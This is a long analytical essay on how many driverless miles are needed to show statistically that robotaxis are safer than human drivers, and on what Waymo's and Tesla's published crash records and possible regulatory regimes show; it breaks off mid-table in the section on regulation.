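Suppose a car crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The number of crashes in m miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of exactly k crashes is

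e^(−rm) · (rm)^k / k!

For no crashes at all, k is 0 and the formula reduces to e^(−rm). Setting that to 5% gives

**m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r**

If a car's true crash rate were r or higher, it would have at most a 5% chance of driving 3/r miles without a crash. Statisticians therefore say that a car that drives that far without a crash has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is below r. The probability that the car is safe may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving systems, contains the same formula (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

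| Event | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 200,000 miles a week | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 4 weeks | 1 to 2 days |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 0.34 | 9 million | 10 months | 2 weeks |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.21 | 14 million | 16 months | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 26 years | 16 months |

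The first three rates are Waymo's benchmarks for all its cities combined, and the last is the American average for 2013. Tesla passed a million miles without monitors in early September 2026. That was enough to test for injury crashes, but about a fourteenth of the distance needed for serious ones.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 95% chance of crashing before it completes the distance, so a company may want to allow for some crashes. The test must cover about 4.7/r miles if the company allows one crash, and about 6.3/r if it allows two. For serious crashes, those distances are 23 million and 30 million miles.

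The company has to choose the number of miles in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a failed test makes it easier for a bad car to pass. If a company restarted its count after every serious crash, a car no safer than human drivers would eventually complete 14 million clean miles by luck. This would take about 90 million miles on average, or less than six months at 4 million miles a week.

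### The 275 million miles

The death rate in the table comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that before release, companies couldn't show by test-driving alone that their cars killed no more people than human drivers do.

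Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million driverless miles in four cities by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million in five cities by June 2026. At that pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, they would have passed 275 million in early July.

This doesn't overturn RAND's conclusion, because Waymo drove those miles after release and with many versions of its software. The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths, even in crashes that someone else caused.

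Small differences take much longer to detect. If a car's death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a company would need 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing that the car was safer. At 4 million miles a week, that would take Waymo about 55 years. If the death rate were only 5% lower, the company would need 215 billion miles. For injuries, Kalra and Paddock estimate that detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles.

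More data on human drivers would hardly help. Waymo calculates that once the human figures cover more than 100 million miles, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller driverless fleet. If a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. But a company with an ordinary mix could still have twice as many crashes of every type.

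### What a small first stage saves

Suppose a company releases a car that has serious crashes at twice the human rate, or 0.42 per million miles. Over a first stage of 14 million miles, its cars would have about six serious crashes, three more than human drivers would have had. If the company instead went straight to 4 million miles a week, its cars would have about 87 in a year, 44 more than human drivers would have had.

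The company gets that saving only if it notices the problem and stops the cars. Suppose it decides beforehand to stop them at the first, fourth or seventh serious crash within the 14 million miles. The middle columns show how often it would stop cars with different true crash rates.

| Stop at serious crash number | A tenth of the human rate | Half the human rate | The human rate | Twice the human rate | Extra serious crashes in the year, at twice the human rate |
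|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 77% | 95% | 99.7% | 0.6 |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 34% | 84% | 8 |
| 7 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 37% | 28 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the company drives any car that gets through the first stage at full scale for the rest of the year without checking again. Stopping at the first crash almost always catches the dangerous car, but it also stops most cars that are twice as safe as human drivers. Waiting for the seventh crash rarely stops a car that is as safe as human drivers, but misses the dangerous car nearly two-thirds of the time.

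The choice depends partly on the burden of proof. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) distinguishes between assuming a car is unsafe until the evidence shows it is safe and assuming it is safe until the evidence shows it is unsafe. Under the second assumption, a company benefits from testing too little, because a short test will hardly ever prove that a car is dangerous.

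A company can learn faster by counting all injury crashes, which are about 18 times as common for human drivers as serious ones. Suppose the car also has injury crashes at twice the human rate, and the company will stop it if it has 18 of them within 3 million miles. The company would stop this car about 86% of the time, and would stop a car that matched human drivers only about 4% of the time. This rule would miss the invented car in the opening section, which had injury crashes less often than human drivers but serious crashes more often, so the company also has to count serious crashes separately.

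### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

A sequential test lets a company check its results after every crash without making a false result more likely. The best-known version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two possible crash rates explain the record so far. To tell the human rate of serious crashes from twice that rate, the company keeps a score:

score = 0.693 × crashes − 0.21 × million miles

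Each crash adds 0.693 to the score, the natural logarithm of 2, because a crash is twice as likely with the more dangerous car. Each million miles subtracts 0.21, the difference between the two crash rates. The company stops the cars if the score reaches +2.94 and moves to the next stage if it falls to −2.94. With these limits, the chance of stopping the safer car is about 5%, and so is the chance of moving the more dangerous one to the next stage.

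The cars pass after 14 million miles with no serious crashes, and each serious crash adds 3.3 million miles to the distance they need. Five such crashes in the first 2.4 million miles would stop the cars immediately.

On average, the test would stop a car with twice the human rate after about 35 million miles. A test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 75 million. The sequential test would therefore allow about 7 extra serious crashes instead of 16. A car with a tenth of the human rate would pass after about 15 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues rate sequential testing as ready for practical use, unlike most of the shortcuts they review.

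Medical researchers also stop trials early, and people have used this to argue both for and against robotaxis. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post from December 2025, quotes a neurosurgeon who wants cities to expand driverless services quickly, just as doctors end a trial when a treatment is clearly working. It also quotes the co-author of a book on autonomous vehicles, who says a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. But the number of deaths alone can't show which of them is right, because the people monitoring a drug trial compare patients who got the drug with patients who didn't. For driverless cars, the comparison is with human drivers on the same roads.

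### Counting what the company knew before

The 3/r rule doesn't use what the company learned from simulation, track tests and supervised driving. Bayesian methods combine that earlier knowledge with the road record. They usually require a probability for every possible crash rate, which nobody can supply without guessing, and when crashes are rare the result depends heavily on those guesses.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The company states only how confident it is, θ, that the true rate is at or below some ambitious target, ε. The method then considers every set of probabilities that fits this statement and uses the most pessimistic one. After n miles without a failure, confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

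θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

In this worst case, a car that misses the target has a rate only just above p, since a much more dangerous car would probably have failed already. To reach confidence c, the company needs

**n = ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)**

If p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, a company that starts out 90% confident of meeting the target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that its death rate is at most p, compared with 275 million under the 3/r rule. A company that starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. For serious crashes, by the same formula, a company that starts out 90% confident needs about 3.6 million miles instead of 14 million.

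The number of miles needed therefore depends heavily on θ. If the company started out 95% confident, it would need no road miles, and a company that wants to launch can easily convince itself that it is 95% confident. Someone independent should set θ before the cars go on the road, perhaps after checking how often the company's earlier predictions came true.

Once there are failures, Zhao and colleagues' method can require far more miles than the standard method. With 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which the standard method requires 5 billion, even with 90% initial confidence.

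### How far a clean record reaches

A company deciding on its next rollout stage may only need to know whether the cars are likely to get through that stage without a mishap. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how far ahead a record without mishaps can support such a prediction, a distance they call the confidence horizon.

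Let P be the initial probability that the driving system has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose the cars have driven T miles without a mishap and the company wants to drive another kT. If there is a fault, let s be the chance that it would have stayed hidden so far. The chance of getting through the next stage without a mishap is then at least the lowest value, over every possible s, of

[P + (1 − P)s^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)s]

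If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the value is lowest, at 94%, when s is about 0.7. So the most worrying fault is rare enough to have probably stayed hidden, but common enough to show up soon. With those numbers, a million clean miles would support a next stage of 5 million.

A growing fleet covers that distance sooner. If a company adds cars at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about another 17 months of driving, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In another example, doubling the rate of production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8.

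Bishop and colleagues think this method works best for machines with simple jobs, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. A robotaxi's software is too complex for anybody to be 90% sure that it has no dangerous fault. For ordinary cars, they suggest using the method only in the early period, with P as the probability that any dangerous fault is too rare to matter in that time. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence built up so far, and even a car that meets its safety target will eventually have one.

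*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture, also raises an ethical objection. It argues that building confidence from miles without a mishap and releasing software updates in phases both expose other road users to undue risk, and it proposes building on the safety case instead. The objection is strongest for the first stage, when there is no road record and the public's safety depends entirely on the company's P. A good safety case would give better grounds for P, but it couldn't remove the uncertainty.

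### When old miles count for less

These calculations use average crash rates, which can mislead when the miles come from unusually safe roads. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.10 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. By the 3/r rule, a company needs about 30 million miles without a serious crash in Phoenix, but only 8 million in San Francisco. If it drove 14 million miles in Phoenix without one and used the all-city benchmark, it would claim 95% confidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. But a car no safer than Phoenix's drivers would have a 25% chance of the same record.

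Crashes may also come in clusters, like the mistakes in construction zones. If a fault tends to cause three serious crashes at a time, there are a third as many separate events, so the company needs 9/r miles, or about 43 million, to learn as much as it would from 14 million miles with independent crashes.

Software updates are harder to deal with, because the company can never be completely sure that a new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect of that doubt in an example where the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

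| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles without a death needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is far larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed in total because the company began with 90% confidence that the old version met an ambitious target, and it has no such direct confidence in the new one. It knows only that the new version is probably no worse, and the 20% doubt takes many miles to remove. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version even makes the claim harder to support, because it makes it more likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and in the worst case the new version is worse exactly when the old one was that safe.

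Miles driven safely in one city or season can also count for much less as evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through the winter and is about to drive in summer with unchanged software. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones.

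### Learning from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a company can count plenty of them in a small first stage. The calculation splits the crash rate in two:

serious crashes per mile = near misses per mile × chance that a near miss becomes a serious crash

The company can measure the rate of near misses quickly. The share of near misses that become serious crashes is as hard to measure as the crash rate itself, so the company might reuse the figure from an older version of the software. Suppose the old version had 50 near misses per million miles and 1 in 500 became a serious crash, which makes 0.10 serious crashes per million miles. An update halves the near misses to 25, but those that remain happen at higher speeds and are three times as likely to become serious crashes. The rate of serious crashes rises to 0.15 per million miles, but a company that tracked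 only near misses would believe the update had halved it.

Researchers haven't settled how well such indicators predict injuries. Bishop and colleagues call the link between early indicators and actual safety a major concern. Even minor crashes are an uncertain predictor of serious ones. Human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo's figures imply about one for every 60, so a ratio measured on human drivers can be badly wrong for software. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers by safety drivers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

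Companies also need to record what kind of failure occurred. A monitor that decides when to brake can fail by braking for nothing or by not braking for a pedestrian. If the log gives only the total number of failures, an assessor might try to be cautious by assuming the worst mix of the two. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even this cautious approach can dangerously overstate the software's reliability.

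Some near misses reveal a fault without any statistics, as when an empty Waymo car drove into a flood in San Antonio. It is harder to learn whether a fix has worked. In the first six months or so of public freeway rides, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones on three days, or about once every two months. By the 3/r rule, Waymo needed about six months without another incident, with similar amounts of freeway driving, to be 95% confident that its June fix had reduced that rate at all. The next incident came a little over four months after freeway driving resumed, and a little over three after passengers returned. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been a 10 to 20% chance of a gap that long.

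## What the crash records of released vehicles show

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that has published enough driverless mileage to compare its serious crashes with those of human drivers. Tesla has published enough to compare common injury crashes, but not severe ones. The public figures for Zoox, Cruise and Baidu are too incomplete for a fair comparison.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, meaning miles without a human driver or safety driver in the car. Waymo compares the crashes in those miles with its benchmark for human drivers.

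| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
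| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo plots its confidence intervals in charts. The ranges in the table are approximations that treat the human rate as exact and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

Waymo counted only three serious crashes, so small counting errors matter. It counts a crash as serious if it reported an alleged serious or fatal injury to NHTSA and the police report recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Until Waymo gets the police report, it doesn't count the crash as serious. If it were still waiting for police reports on three more serious crashes, including them would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

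Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over this distance, too few to show whether the cars had halved the risk or left it unchanged. Waymo points instead to its simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

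| Area | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Serious crashes (expected from human drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 (10) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 (33) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 (10) |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 (4) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 (2) |

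The reductions differ between cities mainly because the human crash rates do. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo has only 1.2 times as many. Dense traffic may raise the software's crash rate much less than it raises people's, or the San Francisco benchmark may be too high. Airbag deployments are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone reports a minor injury. The human rate of airbag crashes is only about 1.5 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the injury benchmark may partly reflect local habits in recording injuries, or more pedestrians and cyclists. But Waymo also has 84% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, so the injury benchmark isn't the only evidence of its good result there.

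The human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes a correction for crashes that the police never hear about. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, rather than 82% fewer.

The adjustment for streets weights human crash rates by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet splits its miles equally between the two areas, the fair benchmark is 4, because human drivers would average that with the fleet's mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment using small map squares and publishes the figures for each square.

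Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

### What insurers found

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including two by Kusano and colleagues that compared its crashes with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles (2024) and 56.7 million miles (2025). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the later result as 79% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has stayed at around 80% as the mileage has grown. Peer reviewers can check the method, but they can't look for crashes that a company failed to report.

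The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, measured harm by insurance claims instead. The first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

These studies count claims by other people against Waymo, so unlike crash counts, they partly reflect who was to blame. The later study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Very little of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from having newer cars with better safety equipment.

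The most independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' institute. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years in *Rise of the machines* (July 2026). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they started with the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and then dropped about a quarter of the remaining reports because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or there had been no real crash.

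That left 736 crashes involving several companies. The researchers read the written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard. Of the 89 that involved Waymo, 64 happened during about 50 million miles of driverless operation.

| Compared with human drivers | Difference in Waymo's rate |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
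| Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police, and they could have erred in either direction. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes instead of 64. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, out of the 577 crashes they set aside for all companies. They may well have counted too many crashes instead, since real drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would.

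The study found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%) or Los Angeles (71%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but Waymo had only started operating there in 2024, and the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If drivers or police there record fewer minor crashes than elsewhere, the human crash rate, and therefore Waymo's advantage, would be understated. That would also explain why Waymo does so well there on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

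IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports. But if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about fivefold or hide four out of five injury crashes. Hiding that many crashes for years would be very hard, because injured people can hire lawyers and talk to reporters.

### Do the objections change the result?

Streetsblog USA also argues that the average human driver is far too low a bar. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the average driver's, so careful drivers would do better than Waymo only if the average driver's own carelessness caused more than 82% of their injury crashes. That seems unlikely, because careful drivers get hit by other people too.

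The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises two other problems with the IIHS study. One is that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. This probably doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and Waymo's reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all at least as large as its reduction for injury crashes overall. Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys, and its airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

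Empty driving also adds traffic. Kara Kockelman, an engineering professor at the University of Texas, told KEDT that about half of autonomous vehicles' miles will be empty. If so, each mile a passenger rides takes two miles of driving, and Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles. For a passenger who would otherwise have driven, that is still 64% below the human benchmark. But Kockelman also thinks the cars mostly take riders from public transport. A passenger who switches from a bus that would have run anyway replaces no driving, so her trip adds a little risk to the street however well the robotaxi drives.

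The Inquirer also objects that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways; the company says it has driven too few miles on them to compare. The results are therefore fair for city streets but can't be extended to freeways. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 without hitting anyone, so even a crash rate that included freeways might have missed that danger.

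The comparison also leaves out crashes that a robotaxi helps to cause without being touched, such as when a stopped Waymo makes a van swerve into a cyclist. Police data on human drivers omit untouched vehicles too, so the same rule applies to both. But the rule would favour Waymo if its cars stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

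Averaging over many versions of the software could hide a recent decline in safety. Subtracting Waymo's (2026) totals for the first 220 million miles from the later totals gives a rough result for the spring of 2026. Waymo's cars had about 28 injury crashes over those 50.7 million miles, or 0.55 per million, compared with about 0.70 before. Rounding could move the 0.55 by about 0.1 either way. The same subtraction suggests the cars had no new serious crashes that quarter, when human drivers would have had about eight, though some police reports may not have arrived. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at 170 million miles, according to Waymo (2026), so the long-run figures show no decline in safety either.

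### Tesla's cars without monitors

Tesla's October 2026 report covers 3.11 million miles that its robotaxis drove without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. About two-thirds of the miles were in Austin, so Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is a reasonable but imperfect comparison.

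| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles in Austin | Expected over 3.11 million miles | Chance of none if Tesla only matched human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.25 | 10.1 | Under 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 2.32 | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.5 | 59% |

If the report is right, Tesla's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have on similar streets. But they could have driven this distance without a serious crash even if they were considerably more dangerous than human drivers. By the 3/r rule, that record only rules out rates above about 0.96 serious crashes per million miles, more than five times the human rate.

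Tesla needs to drive about 18 million miles without a serious crash to show that its cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers in Austin. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that its cars drove 558,000 driverless miles in their best week so far. At that pace, Tesla would reach 18 million miles about six months later.

The human rates may be too high for Tesla's driving. Waymo weights its Austin benchmark towards the streets its cars use, and almost a third of Tesla's miles were in other cities. Tesla's robotaxis also avoided the most dangerous hours. In September they ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. However, Tesla's estimate for human drivers is similar for injuries, at 9.1 injury crashes, but lower for airbag deployments, at 4.1. Even if the right injury benchmark were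 half of Waymo's, human drivers would have had about five injury crashes on average, and the chance of their having none would be under 1%.

Tesla's count of zero injury crashes is disputed. Motorhead, a newsletter by a Tesla critic, counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data through September, including one in which somebody went to hospital. Tesla may define an injury differently, or one of the two may have made a mistake. A single injury crash would still be far below the ten expected, but it would make Tesla's reporting less trustworthy, and outsiders rely on that reporting for the mileage.

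Tesla also leaves out the miles driven with a safety monitor on board. Motorhead counts 19 crashes in those miles, two of them with injuries. Excluding those miles makes sense for measuring how the cars drive alone. But Tesla decides when a monitor is no longer needed, so the driverless total comes from the places and periods in which it was most confident.

The driverless crashes so far have happened at low speeds. In all 43 reports on Tesla robotaxis, with and without monitors, the highest speed before the crash was 29 mph and the median was 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. The median includes stationary cars that somebody else hit, so it isn't a typical driving speed. The robotaxis mostly stay on slower streets and off highways, so the record can't show how well the software would handle a hazard at 60 mph.

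Critics have also made Tesla's record look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) discussed a claim that Tesla's robotaxis were four times worse than human drivers, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. Many of those crashes were scrapes that a person wouldn't report. If 22% were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06. Because monitors were on board for most of those miles, even that figure wouldn't show how well the software drove by itself.

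Motorhead similarly warns that driverless crashes surged from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla's total mileage without monitors grew faster, from 380,000 miles by late July to nearly two million by the end of September. The crash rate therefore fell from roughly 24 per million miles through July to roughly 9 in August and September, though both rates are based on few crashes.

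In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. If it were all driverless, Tesla would have had to average about 1.1 million miles a week since the October report, twice its previous best. Until Tesla reports driverless miles separately, nobody can use the total to calculate a driverless crash rate.

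### The Cybercab's eight crashes

Within about two months of the Cybercab's first public rides, NHTSA had eight crashes involving it on file. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes them.

Four of the crashes were in the robotaxi service in Austin, at 5 mph or less and without injuries. Other drivers caused two of them, by reversing into one Cybercab and running into the back of another. In the other two, the software seems to have misjudged the ground. One Cybercab, with a monitor on board, drove into a large water-filled pothole. Another was carrying a passenger when it drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. That was harmless at 3 mph on an empty pavement, but it could have badly hurt somebody standing there.

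The other four crashes involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, in Philadelphia, Austin, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. One test car hit a passenger car on a highway at 53 mph, and the outcome is unknown. Two of the other crashes caused minor injuries, and someone went to hospital after one of them. Tesla withheld the written accounts, so the public can't tell who was at fault.

Tesla filed these four as driver-assistance crashes. Companies don't have to report minor driver-assistance crashes, so there may have been others. The eight crashes can't be combined into one Cybercab crash rate, because half involved a supervising driver and the mileage of those test cars isn't in Tesla's October report or otherwise public.

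### Supervised driver assistance

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Motorhead, the company says that cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure measures the software and an attentive owner together. As with safety drivers, good supervision can keep the collision rate low even when the software is bad.

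One of Tesla's two comparisons is with its own cars driven manually, which keeps the vehicles similar. But owners choose when to switch the system on, and they may drive manually in heavy rain or through confusing roadworks. If they do, the comparison favors the system because people drive the hardest miles.

The other comparison is with the American average, which Tesla estimates from federal samples of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Those samples don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla's data do, so Tesla splits the average by road type using the pattern in its own hand-driven cars. It acknowledges that such assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The national average also includes many older cars without modern safety equipment.

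Motorhead reports that driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and that mileage grew more slowly. City driving also rose from 36% to 42% of total mileage, so some of the increase may come from harder roads rather than worse software.

Tesla's crash figures for supervised driving can't be meaningfully compared with the robotaxi record. Fortune cites Tesla's claim of one crash every 6.36 million miles for supervised driving in the third quarter of 2025, while the driverless robotaxis had one reported crash about every 80,000 miles. Much of that 80-fold gap probably comes from different definitions of a crash, since Tesla's comparison focuses on major collisions while the robotaxi reports include slow bumps in car parks.

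### Companies without a usable rate

IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox between 2021 and 2024, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Zoox hadn't provided its mileage. Ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but an excellent one over 20 million. In April 2026, IIHS asked NHTSA to make every company report its monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026).

Cruise had 50 such crashes, more than half as many as Waymo, and by October 2023 it claimed to have driven more than five million miles. The IIHS totals imply that roughly 20 to 45 of the 50 crashes happened without a safety driver. If those all happened over five million driverless miles, the rate would be 4 to 9 per million miles. That suggests Cruise may have been no safer than human drivers, and perhaps only about half as safe. But the crashes and the miles may not cover the same period, and Cruise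 drove mostly in San Francisco, where human drivers crash more than average. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether Cruise released cars that were less safe than human drivers.

Baidu's large total of autonomous kilometres may include supervised driving, and NHTSA's reporting order doesn't cover crashes in China. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for Baidu's driverless cars without matching figures for driverless crashes and distance.

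### What the records suggest about incentives

In the two driverless fleets with usable records, injuries seem to have been less common than with human drivers from early on. Waymo had no injury claims in the 3.8 million miles covered by the first Swiss Re study, and Tesla had at most one reported injury crash in its first two to three million driverless miles.

That is evidence against the most pessimistic view of competition, but only for common injuries. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one serious crash over the first 3.8 million miles, so a company with worse software could easily have had the same clean record. Waymo had simulations and supervised driving to rely on, but its road record was still too short to show whether its cars were safer in the crashes that matter most, as they later turned out to be.

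The companies also choose which miles enter the record. Waymo put its staff back behind the wheel on freeways after California's ban, so any driving mistakes there no longer affect its rider-only rate. Tesla's robotaxis avoid highways. These are sensible precautions for releasing a car safely, but they mean that a good crash rate shows that a company has chosen roads its software can handle. That rate may not last when investors want the service to expand.

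Companies also choose whether to publish their mileage. Waymo's results are very good, so publishing them wins it customers and political support. A company with a poor record has a strong reason to keep its mileage private, and so does a small company with a decent record, since one unlucky crash could make its rate look terrible. A missing rate is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof of danger, and Waymo's results are probably better than those of the companies that publish less.

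These records also can't show that liability or reputation made Waymo careful. Cruise operated in the same city, under the same state regulators and courts, and also had a rich parent company. Yet it kept carrying passengers in cars with a fault that led one of them to drag a woman along the street. If companies under similar pressures can differ as much as Waymo and Cruise did, a city deciding whether to admit a new robotaxi company can't judge how safe that company's cars are from those pressures or from Waymo's record.

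## What regulators can require, delay or stop

Governments can regulate the release of self-driving cars in two ways. Under self-certification, a company declares that its car meets the rules and starts selling or running it, and the regulator steps in afterwards if something looks wrong. Under prior approval, the company can't release the car until the regulator has accepted its evidence. The United States uses self-certification for vehicles, but some states add prior approval for driverless operation.

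### One dangerous car under each system

Suppose a company wants to release 5,000 robotaxis that each drive 200 miles a day. The company believes they are safe, but they have serious crashes at twice the human rate, which is 0.21 per million miles. Suppose also that a regulator needs six months of road evidence to prove this and stop the robotaxis.

| System | Cars on the road | Extra serious crashes in six months |
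|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | 5,000 | 38 |
| Prior approval, and the regulator spots the problem | 0 | 0 |
| Prior approval, and the regulator misses it | 5,000 | 38 |
| Prior approval with a first stage of 100 cars, and the regulator misses it | 100 | 0.8 |

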